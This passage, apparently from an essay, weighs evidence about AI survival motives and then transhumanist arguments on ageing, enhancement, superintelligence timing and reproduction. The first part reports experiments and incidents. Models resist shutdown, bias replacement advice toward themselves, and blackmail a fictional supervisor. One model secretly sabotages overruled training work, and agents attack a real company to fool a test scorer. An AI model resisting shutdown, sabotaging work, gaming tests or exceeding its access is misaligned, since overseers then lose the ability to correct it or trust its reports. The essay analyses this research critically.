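A machine without that goal might stay for a very long time. Sentient life could evolve again after the last human and the last wild animal had died, so the machine would have a reason to keep watch. If it were conscious, its own suffering would count too, and it should continue only while it prevents more suffering than it undergoes. If it suffers one unit a year and prevents only half a unit on average, it should stop or build a guard that feels nothing to take over.

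## What present AI systems show about these motives

Researchers can now threaten AI systems with shutdown and watch what they do. Most are language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In tests, some have evaded shutdown or blackmailed a fictional manager, and in July 2026 several hundred of them attacked a real company. These actions could come from a wish to survive or gain power, or from something much more limited.

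### A test for a motive

Suppose a hotel porter stays at the front desk all night. He may like being there, but the manager may have told him to stay, or he may be waiting for a late guest. We would have better evidence that he wants to be there if he stayed without being asked, no matter how the manager described his duties, and even after the last guest had gone to bed.

An AI system's behaviour is likewise good evidence of a motive of its own if it meets three conditions:

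- It persists when researchers describe the situation in different words.
- It appears without instruction.
- It continues when it doesn't serve the assigned task.

A system that avoids shutdown only to finish its work, like the flight-booking system, fails the third condition because its reason to survive comes from the task. A system may also avoid shutdown because it is imitating the people or fictional machines in the text it learned from. If so, its behaviour should vary with the role or story that researchers give it.

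### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the experiment Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, all released in 2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

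The models had instructions to solve the problems, and nothing indicated that shutdown would do more than interrupt this work. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure only to 67%. It fell to 2% when the researchers told the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

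Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the original instructions, it complied immediately in 7% of runs. A warning that it should allow shutdown raised this to 84%. When the instructions also gave shutdown priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. The same instructions removed resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three models still complied when they expected a newer model to replace them.

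In another version, the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. A model that wanted to keep running would have had as much reason to resist then as before, so the behaviour fails the third condition. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority. Gemini also sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The models could still have a mild preference for survival, but these results give little reason to believe they do.

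Some defenders of instrumental convergence reply that they expected this, because the model had a task to finish and saw that shutdown would prevent it. If every new task gives a system a new reason to stay on, it may not matter that the reason disappears between tasks. This is a fair reply, but a motive that comes from a task is much less dangerous if people can reliably cancel it with a one-sentence instruction. In this experiment they usually could, although Grok 4 needed a very emphatic instruction, and the evidence comes from a single harmless task.

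### Arguing for whichever side

Asking a model whether it wants to survive reveals little, because its makers may have trained it to say no. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues looked for inconsistent advice instead in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it, and asked whether to make the switch. The replacement's average score was higher by up to five percentage points. The model answered once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement. Since the scores were the same both times, its advice should have been too. Its self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which it favoured whichever system it was playing.

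Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, built from many combinations of wording. Thirteen had rates above 40%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. Random choices would produce a score of 25%, but they would also go against the model's own role in 25% of cases, which hardly ever happened. When playing the system in use, models often invented risks of switching, then dismissed the same risks when playing the replacement. They did this most when the two systems' scores were close and either choice was easy to defend.

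This bias comes closer to passing the test than the resistance to shutdown does. It persists across wordings, and it doesn't serve the task, because it makes the advice less reliable. It persisted even when keeping the old system would have been a security risk. But the model favours a role it has only just been given, so the bias doesn't show that it would prefer either system without that role.

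The bias also depended on how the researchers described the role, shrinking when they presented the replacement as a continuation of the model and growing when they presented it as a competitor. More reasoning usually reduced the bias. For example, one OpenAI model's rate fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. If the models had been working out that survival would serve their goals, one might have expected more reasoning to increase the bias.

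### Blackmail at five o'clock

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to a company's fictional emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested versions of this scenario on models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Some models used blackmail even when the planned replacement had the same goal. Blackmail did little to advance the goal in that case, as with the seed-bank machine whose managers offer it a faithful successor.

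According to The Jerusalem Post, models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm, and behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55% of runs in which it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test.

The blackmail therefore arguably meets all three conditions. However, the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. They had also supplied an affair, a deadline and a guilty man who could call off the shutdown. In thrillers, this setup usually leads to blackmail, so the model may have been following a familiar plot.

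In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think something similar explains the blackmail. They conclude that it came mainly from a gap in Anthropic's later training, rather than from that training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which it didn't practise using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how an AI would behave. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

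Two experiments support this explanation. The first was a related test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In the second, the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

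The second result shows that fiction can change how a model responds to a threat to its existence. A fixed desire to survive would be less likely to depend on the model's name or on which stories it had read. The result doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

### Newer models

Since 2025, developers have largely stopped their models from failing the original blackmail tests, but a model that passes them may still misbehave in other situations. After training on thousands of similar dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. They had more lasting success with training on examples in which Claude advises a person facing a moral dilemma and explains its reasons.

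*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, an AI research agent had to carry out training that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, after managers had overruled the agent's objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, although most of them sometimes blocked or changed the work and said so.

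Here the agents seemed to be protecting a model's welfare more than their own survival, although Lynch and colleagues saw similar sabotage by Gemini in another simulation, where it faced shutdown. They warn that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates don't show how often models would fail elsewhere. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Even a perfect record over 20 runs doesn't rule out a true failure rate of nearly 14%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

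Developers' own reports are often less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 finds "no new concerning alignment properties", but this is a general judgement of the model's behaviour and does not measure its attitude to shutdown.

### Can it copy itself, and would it?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tests whether models can do the individual steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and getting a copy running on it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

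Tests of self-copying measure a model's ability, but they don't show whether it would try without instruction, because the testers tell it what to attempt. Success rates on separate steps also overstate the chance of completing them all. If copying took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 8% of the time, though a system that could retry failed steps would do better.

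There is much less evidence about whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves than about whether they can. Hao and Ho's models approved more copies of themselves after training changed what they used "I" to refer to, but the models were only answering questions. The rise in ability still matters because a system that can copy itself may do so to pursue some other goal.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

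In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the attack was real, it avoids one weakness of the fictional scenarios, though the agents were still taking a test.

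OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to fool it.

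Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they recognised that doing so was outside their assigned tasks, so the attack meets the second condition. If the assigned task was to find genuine flaws, it arguably meets the third too. But the attack still served the aim of getting a passing score. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the same inquiry, says that agents also joined in to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and credentials. They sought access to more computers mainly because it might help them pass, which is how an instrumental goal of expansion would begin. The investigators didn't identify expansion for its own sake as a main motive.

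A wish to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective", and some deliberately ended their own runs. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget. An agent that valued its own running process above all would be very unlikely to choose to stop, but it would lose little by stopping if it identified with the underlying model or the shared project, because both would continue. The agents may have learned to cooperate like this from training on tasks, human writing about teams, or both.

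The investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 long transcripts. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what drives its behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper investigation should ask whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training caused the misbehaviour. Answering the first would help distinguish a wish to pass one test from a more general desire for power.

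### From imitation to motive

Pursuit of the task best explains the resistance to shutdown and most of the Hugging Face attack. Imitation better explains the blackmail and the loyalty to assigned roles. It may also explain a University of California study in which models protected other models from shutdown. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might have learned from human data to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either would be surprising in models that cared only about their own survival.

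But imitation doesn't rule out a motive. A child who copies her mother's fear of dogs ends up afraid of dogs. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes something similar in an AI model. Researchers trained the model on short answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, if someone asked whether it was alive, it would say not biologically, but add that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and knowledge of its users. They then tested it in 36 new scenarios, in conversations of up to eight turns. It still argued for its own survival, most strongly after training on answers that gave it a personal stake.

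The model had learned to argue, which is much less serious than sabotaging a shutdown script. In one conversation it scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation without refusing or deceiving anyone. But its behaviour carried over to new situations without new instructions. It had begun to acquire a motive by imitation, in the thin sense in which Good's homing missile has one. Developers who want to know whether a model has a goal of its own therefore need to find out how widely the behaviour persists as well as where it came from.

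No experiment so far has clearly shown that present AI systems have a general wish to survive, reproduce or expand, independent of their tasks and roles. Perhaps the closest evidence is a test in which a system blackmailed a supervisor who planned to replace it with another system that had the same goal, but cues in the fictional scenario make the result hard to interpret.

### How far the evidence reaches

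Existing systems sometimes infer that staying on would help them achieve their goals and act on that inference, as the argument for instrumental convergence requires. This is evidence that a superintelligence could do the same, but it doesn't show what its final goals would be or whether they would last longer than one task.

Among these models, differences in training seem to matter more than differences in ability, and the results do not show that greater capability produces these motives. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answer more than 80% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but their self-preservation rates differ by nearly 58 percentage points. Mistral-Nemo, a much weaker model, answers 35% of the questions correctly and has a self-preservation rate of 77%.

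Good behaviour is also harder to interpret in a more capable system. If Gemini 3.1 Pro can suspect a test, a superintelligence would probably recognise most tests, and one that wanted to survive might comply until it had a real chance to escape. Tarsney expects power to be most attractive to a system that could overpower everyone else, and present systems have little prospect of doing that.

Even if Gemini 2.5 Pro was complying honestly when it accepted shutdown in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be about three in 1,000. At that rate, a system that received a million shutdown requests a year would refuse about 3,000 of them. If a model resisted during a maths exercise, someone could switch off the computer, but a superintelligence might need to resist successfully only once.

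## The transhumanist case for ending ageing and other limits

Most people want to survive, whereas researchers need elaborate experiments to find out whether a machine does. The debate about people is whether they are right to want much more life than their bodies now allow, and whether anyone should help them get it. Transhumanists answer yes to both questions, and many take a similar view of wanting more intelligence and happiness.

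### A dragon and a railway

Bostrom (2002), in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, presents the case against ageing as a story. A dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every evening, and later a hundred thousand. Nobody can scratch its scales, so the king builds a railway to deliver the victims, who are always the oldest people in the country. Learned men explain that being eaten is part of what it means to be human. Then a researcher finds a material that can pierce the scales. At a public hearing, a small boy asks for his grandmother back, and the king agrees to pay for a missile. The missile takes twelve years to build. It kills the dragon, and the king asks in despair why they didn't start sooner.

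The dragon stands for ageing, which Bostrom says kills about 70 people a minute, or 100,000 a day. Without the dragon, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Death usually deprives a person of good things.
2. Ageing causes most deaths and a great deal of illness.
3. A limit isn't good just because it is natural.
4. People may choose to overcome such a limit.
5. Research into ageing could succeed.
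6. So there are strong reasons to pay for the research, and people may use what it produces.

Two features of the story make the argument look easier than it is. First, the old people in it are as healthy as the young, whereas real ageing makes people ill for years before it kills them. Bostrom allows for this by arguing for a longer healthspan, the part of life in which a person is healthy and active, and says extra years of sickness would be pointless. Second, the dragon is a separate animal, so killing it doesn't change the king's subjects. A treatment that ended ageing would change people's bodies and might change their characters and politics, and most of the objections are about these changes.

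### What death takes away

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us, because it hasn't come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes. The usual reply, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel set out in 1970, is that death harms people by depriving them of the life they would otherwise have had. A cellist who dies in her sleep at 50 feels nothing, but she loses perhaps thirty years of music and friendship. The first premise includes the word "usually" because people with only weeks of agony ahead of them may lose nothing worth having.

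On this account, a death at 90 is bad if the next ten years would have been good. Some people think instead that about seventy years is enough for a full life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suspects that they are confusing the number of years with the illness and loneliness that now come with them. In 2014, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel wrote an essay called "Why I Hope to Die at 75". According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025), his reason was that physical and mental decline makes the later years a burden on people and on those who love them. Because this is an objection to decline, it supports research into ageing if that research can prevent it.

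Most old people want more time, even in poor health. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He also cites a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100, but 64% said that living to 100 or beyond would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that people answer the first question in a way that shows they have come to terms with death. Their answers to the second may only show that they approve of healthy living. The hospital study is better evidence, but it covers only the next year or so of life at about 85, not whether people would want to live another nine hundred years.

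An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so an 80-year-old is about 75 times as likely to die within the year as a 30-year-old. This supports the second premise, even though doctors usually record heart disease or cancer as the cause of death. The doubling also explains why transhumanists prefer research into ageing to research into one disease at a time. Halving the risk of death at every age would add at most about eight years to a life, because it would give each person the risk of someone eight years younger.

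### Three hundred years at forty-two

In *The Makropulos Case*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) questioned whether more life would always be good. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has been 42 for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought this would happen to anyone. He argued that people have reason to go on living because they have what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. A desire for a comfortable chair gives no such reason, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. If Elina's character stays the same forever, everything that could happen to a person like her will eventually have happened, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character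 keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but she will become someone whose desires mean nothing to her now, so she has no reason to look forward to that person's life.

John Martin Fischer (1994) replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. A woman who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it again. But music, good food, sex and prayer can satisfy people again and again, as long as they don't have too much of any one at once. Fischer also thinks that people can care about a future self with a different character, if the changes come about in the right way. A 20-year-old anarchist who will be a contented magistrate at 60 can still reasonably want to reach that age, especially if she changes her mind because of what she learns.

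Fischer's reply works well for a life of several centuries but less well for an endless one. A mind of fixed size can have only so many different thoughts, so it would eventually repeat them, like the tape loop Vinge feared. Bostrom accepts that an extremely long life would need continued mental growth, but enough growth brings back Williams's worry about becoming someone else.

The philosopher Walter Glannon thinks this worry arises much sooner. He argues that nobody should want to live beyond about 200 years, because memories and plans could not connect the start of such a life to its end. Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years. Glannon's argument would also imply that small children should not want to grow up, since adults forget their early childhood and small children don't plan for middle age.

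Ending ageing would not make anyone live forever. Bostrom calculates that if people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Half would die within about 970 years, and only about one in 1,300 would reach the age of 10,000. Anyone who became as bored as Elina could stop taking the treatment. The fable supports only ten more healthy years or an end to ageing, and people can accept the case for either without believing that it would be good to live forever.

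### Numbering our days

The bioethicist Leon Kass opposed even these in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001). *Should we treat aging as a disease?* (2015) quotes his plea to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death". Kass argued that people take their lives seriously because they know their time is limited. He also thought that mortality makes courage possible, since nobody can nobly risk a life they cannot lose, and that pursuing a longer life distracts people from living well. In the fable, the king's adviser on morality argues much the same. Bostrom borrowed the adviser's phrases almost word for word from real opponents of life extension, and he cites Kass.

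Kass is right that people work harder to a deadline, so mocking him doesn't answer him. But most deadlines have nothing to do with dying of old age. A violinist practises on Thursday because the concert is on Saturday, and a father plays with his son because the boy will be six for only a year. People who didn't age could still be brave, because they could still die in a fire, and they would be risking more years of life. The real danger might be timidity, since someone who stood to lose a thousand years might never get on a bicycle.

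*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) rejects both Kass's confidence that mortality is a blessing and the transhumanists' confidence that it is a curse. It argues that humans cannot tell which kind of existence would be better, so it is not rational for them to devote themselves to ending ageing. People could choose a few years at a time, however, which makes this problem less serious than it would be if they had to commit permanently to an ageless life. Bostrom argues that a clear-headed 90-year-old is a better judge than her younger self of whether life is worth continuing at 90, and the same applies at later ages. Choosing this way works less well for changes that would appear only after nearly everyone had stopped ageing, when it might be too late to reverse them.

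Kass's appeal to the natural span of life adds little by itself, because smallpox and toothache are natural too. It is more useful as a warning that the body is complicated and a treatment may remove something it depends on. But ageing is unlikely to have a hidden benefit for the person who ages. Most wild animals die of hunger, infection or predators before they grow old, so natural selection has little effect on how well their bodies hold up in old age.

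### Better minds and better moods

The same reasoning extends beyond lifespan. Bostrom discusses three posthuman capacities: healthspan, cognition (which includes appreciating music and jokes) and emotion. He imagines a person on her 170th birthday who has invented new forms of art, talks with her friends in a language richer than English, and works to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

Bostrom's main argument is that people already try to improve all three capacities, and that those who have most of an ability often want still more. A gifted musician usually practises harder than someone with no ear for music. Bostrom guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where the musician would have no audience to reward the practice. If each improvement is worth having all the way up to the best human performance, it would be strange if the next one were worth nothing. He admits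 that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and that people may be talented partly because they wanted the ability more to begin with.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. Someone climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe should expect to find valuable things out there, because the world outside is so much larger than the valley. It should also expect more dangers. Bostrom accepts this, and claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good.

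The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that radical enhancement could cut people off from what they value. He does not object to modest improvements. But if a woman became so intelligent that her husband seemed like a toddler to her, she might lose interest in his conversation, the novels they both loved and the work she used to be proud of. She might be delighted with her new life, but from the point of view she had before the enhancement, she would have lost most of what made her want to go on living.

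Bostrom replies that children change this much when they grow up, and nobody pities them for it. He thinks people could keep what matters if they chose each step freely, changed slowly, and held on to their memories and many of their relationships. He also concedes that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who opposes it. The comparison with childhood shows that a very large change can be good for someone, but children have few settled commitments to lose, and they are becoming adults like their parents. Agar's objection is therefore a good reason for adults to be careful about enhancing their minds. It has much less force against ending ageing, since a woman who stays physically 40 can go on loving the same husband and the same novels.

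In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce called for biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. An obvious objection is that pain protects people, since those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. Pearce answers that differences between degrees of happiness could also warn people of harm. If a person's mood now ranges from −10 to +10, engineers might shift that range to +70 to +90. Touching a hot stove would then lower her mood from 85 to 71, and she would pull her hand away because 71 felt so much worse.

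Nobody knows whether a brain could work like this. Agony is hard to ignore, but a person in a hurry might ignore a burning hand if it only made her slightly less happy. Bostrom thinks that differently built minds might be able to work this way, but he also counts responding appropriately to events as part of emotional capacity. Someone whose mood fell from 88 to 74 at her brother's funeral might notice the loss without grieving in any way we would recognise. People could reject such a change and still want to cure depression and chronic pain, just as they can want ten more healthy years without wanting to live forever.

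### Who would get the extra years?

The fourth premise is based on the freedom people already have to accept or refuse medical treatment. But one person's long life can affect others, and Bostrom's essay on posthumans deliberately leaves out social consequences. The most common worry is that the rich would stop ageing while everyone else still died at 80.

Banning a treatment for ageing because only the rich could afford it would not give the poor any extra years. Hospitals transplant hearts even though there are not enough for everyone who needs one, and the usual response to unfairness is to improve access. Governments would also have a financial reason to provide a treatment that saved them years of spending on nursing care, though the strength of that reason would depend on the price. A cheap pill could spread as widely as aspirin, but a yearly course of gene therapy might not.

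Entrenched power is harder to deal with. A fortune of $1 million that grows by 3% a year after inflation becomes about $4.4 million in 50 years and $370 million in 200. Heirs can keep a fortune growing too, but they often divide or spend it. Death also makes room for new ideas. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after eminent life scientists died prematurely, researchers who had never worked with them published more in the dead scientists' fields. The worst problem is that old age is sometimes the only thing that removes a dictator.

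Democracies could respond with term limits, retirement rules and taxes on large fortunes, but nobody can impose a term limit on a dictator. Even so, it would be strange to let billions of people die to get rid of a few dozen rulers. These worries are good reasons to change institutions before the treatments arrive. Fewer deaths would also mean a larger population unless births fell.

### What ageing research has achieved

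In a 2004 radio debate, the biologist David Sinclair tried to reassure Kass that medicine could lengthen human life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. Aubrey de Grey (2004) agreed with Kass in *Escape Velocity*, but welcomed the prospect instead of fearing it. De Grey argues that medicine should repair the damage that builds up in an ageing body, much as a mechanic maintains an old car. The first repairs would not have to be perfect, because a 60-year-old who gained 20 years from them could still be alive for the next, better set.

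"Escape velocity" is the point at which treatments add at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about three months a year for much of the past two centuries, so progress would have to be about four times as fast to reach escape velocity.

Life expectancy has recently risen more slowly. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, 2024) studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. It concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) forecast that in rich countries no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. These studies are strong evidence that ordinary medical progress will not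 end ageing. They are much weaker evidence about a treatment that slowed ageing itself, because nobody in the data had one, and Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for that possibility.

Evidence that such treatments are possible comes mostly from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. It also describes treatments that remove senescent cells, which no longer work properly and inflame the cells around them, and epigenetic reprogramming, which partly returns old cells to a younger state. In 2025, researchers led by Linda Partridge reported in *Nature Aging* that mice given two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lived about 30% longer. In January 2026, the company Life Biosciences announced that American regulators had cleared the first human trial of partial epigenetic reprogramming. The trial will treat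 damaged optic nerves, so even complete success would not slow ageing in the rest of the body.

Reprogramming could also be dangerous, because a cell reprogrammed too far can lose its identity and form a tumour. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a cancer biologist, argues that none of the leading proposals is likely to let people live as long as they like. It says the parts of the body depend on each other so closely that doctors could hardly stop ageing without serious side effects. Many researchers have more modest aims. *Ethics of a long life* (2024) distinguishes the science of ageing from the pursuit of radically longer lives, and argues that talk of thousand-year lifespans distracts from practical problems.

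Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing as a whole in people, and a direct test could take decades. Past optimism is also a reason for caution. Bostrom cites a straw poll at a conference on ageing in the early 2000s, in which most participants thought it at least "not improbable" that scientists could thoroughly rejuvenate middle-aged mice within 10 to 20 years. That time has passed, and scientists still can't do this. The fifth premise, that research could succeed, remains plausible, but it is a much better reason to fund research than to expect a cure within any particular person's lifetime.

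### When to launch

A week before the launch in the fable, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would delay the project by about four years, during which the dragon would eat about 146 million. The king orders another week of checks. On these figures, he is right if the checks lower the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point.

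In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the decision to build a superintelligence, which could kill everyone if it went wrong. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could end ageing soon enough to save many people now alive. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, she has 1,400, and if it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. Even a launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

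People could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Bostrom shows that the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

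| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

If safety work is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In the second row, the wait ends when another year would lower the risk by only about two percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year.

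Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for uncertainty about the risk, safety tests, and people who value their first extra century more than their tenth. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Old, ill and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

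The 97% figure depends heavily on people caring about the distant future as much as about next year. If they discount each year by 3%, the rate Bostrom uses in many of his models, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk then falls to about 44%. It rises to about 72% if life after the launch would be twice as good.

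An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can be read as the share of humanity expected to die. Under his simplest model, a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then be preferable. His later models weaken this result because, in them, additional years are worth less to someone who already has many.

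The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. Häggström considers such disclaimers evasive because politicians and executives may act on the conclusion and ignore the qualifications.

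He also objects that most people care about more than their own years of healthy life. He suspects that if someone asked them to accept even a 1% risk of human extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life, they would think the question mad. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. This omission is more serious given the surgical comparison, because a patient may choose a dangerous operation for herself, but a few people launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion others, many of whom had refused.

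Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait before launching superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are. If medicine alone cut the yearly death rate by 90%, the best wait would rise from 9 years to 32 in the example where the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to under 2%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to fund ageing research that doesn't depend on superintelligence, because it would give those people time to wait for a safer superintelligence.

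## Would organic reproduction come to an end?

Medicine that cut the death rate by 90% would leave far fewer deaths to make room for births. Some writers conclude that the old way of having children could not last, and others expect that eventually nobody will have children of flesh and blood at all. Their forecasts make three separate claims:

- Sexual conception ends. Nobody starts a child by having sex and accepting whatever mixture of genes results.
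- Pregnancy ends. Every child develops in a machine until birth.
- Organic offspring end. Nobody makes new people from biological cells, whether by sex, in a laboratory or by cloning. Any new minds are software or machines.

If people stopped having organic offspring, sexual conception and pregnancy would end too, but either could end while people still had organic children. IVF replaces sexual conception but still requires pregnancy. A surgeon might one day move an embryo conceived through sex to an artificial womb, where it would develop without further pregnancy.

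Stanford Law School's *Stem Cell Biology May Revolutionise Reproduction* (2017) describes law professor Hank Greely's forecast that within 20 to 40 years people would no longer have sex to make babies. Clinics would take over conception, but women would still be pregnant. In *The Production of Human Reproduction*, the scholar Esra Kartal Soysal fears a more drastic change. She thinks transhumanists care so much about improving existing adults that their immortality could mean a world without new life. She calls them inconsistent, because they also promise everyone unlimited freedom to have children by any method. But people could have that freedom even if few used it, so the promise fails only if there is no room for all the children people want.

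### Pearce's crowded planet

David Pearce expects exactly this shortage of room. In *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk on the website of BLTC Research, he looks a thousand years ahead and argues roughly as follows:

1. Reading a genome becomes cheap, and parents can choose or alter their children's genes.
2. Most parents choose genes for health and happiness instead of trusting to luck.
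3. Medicine defeats ageing, and nearly everyone takes the treatment.
4. The population grows until the Earth can hold no more.
5. Births therefore become rare, and some authority controls them.
6. People who create a new person so rarely will design that person with great care.
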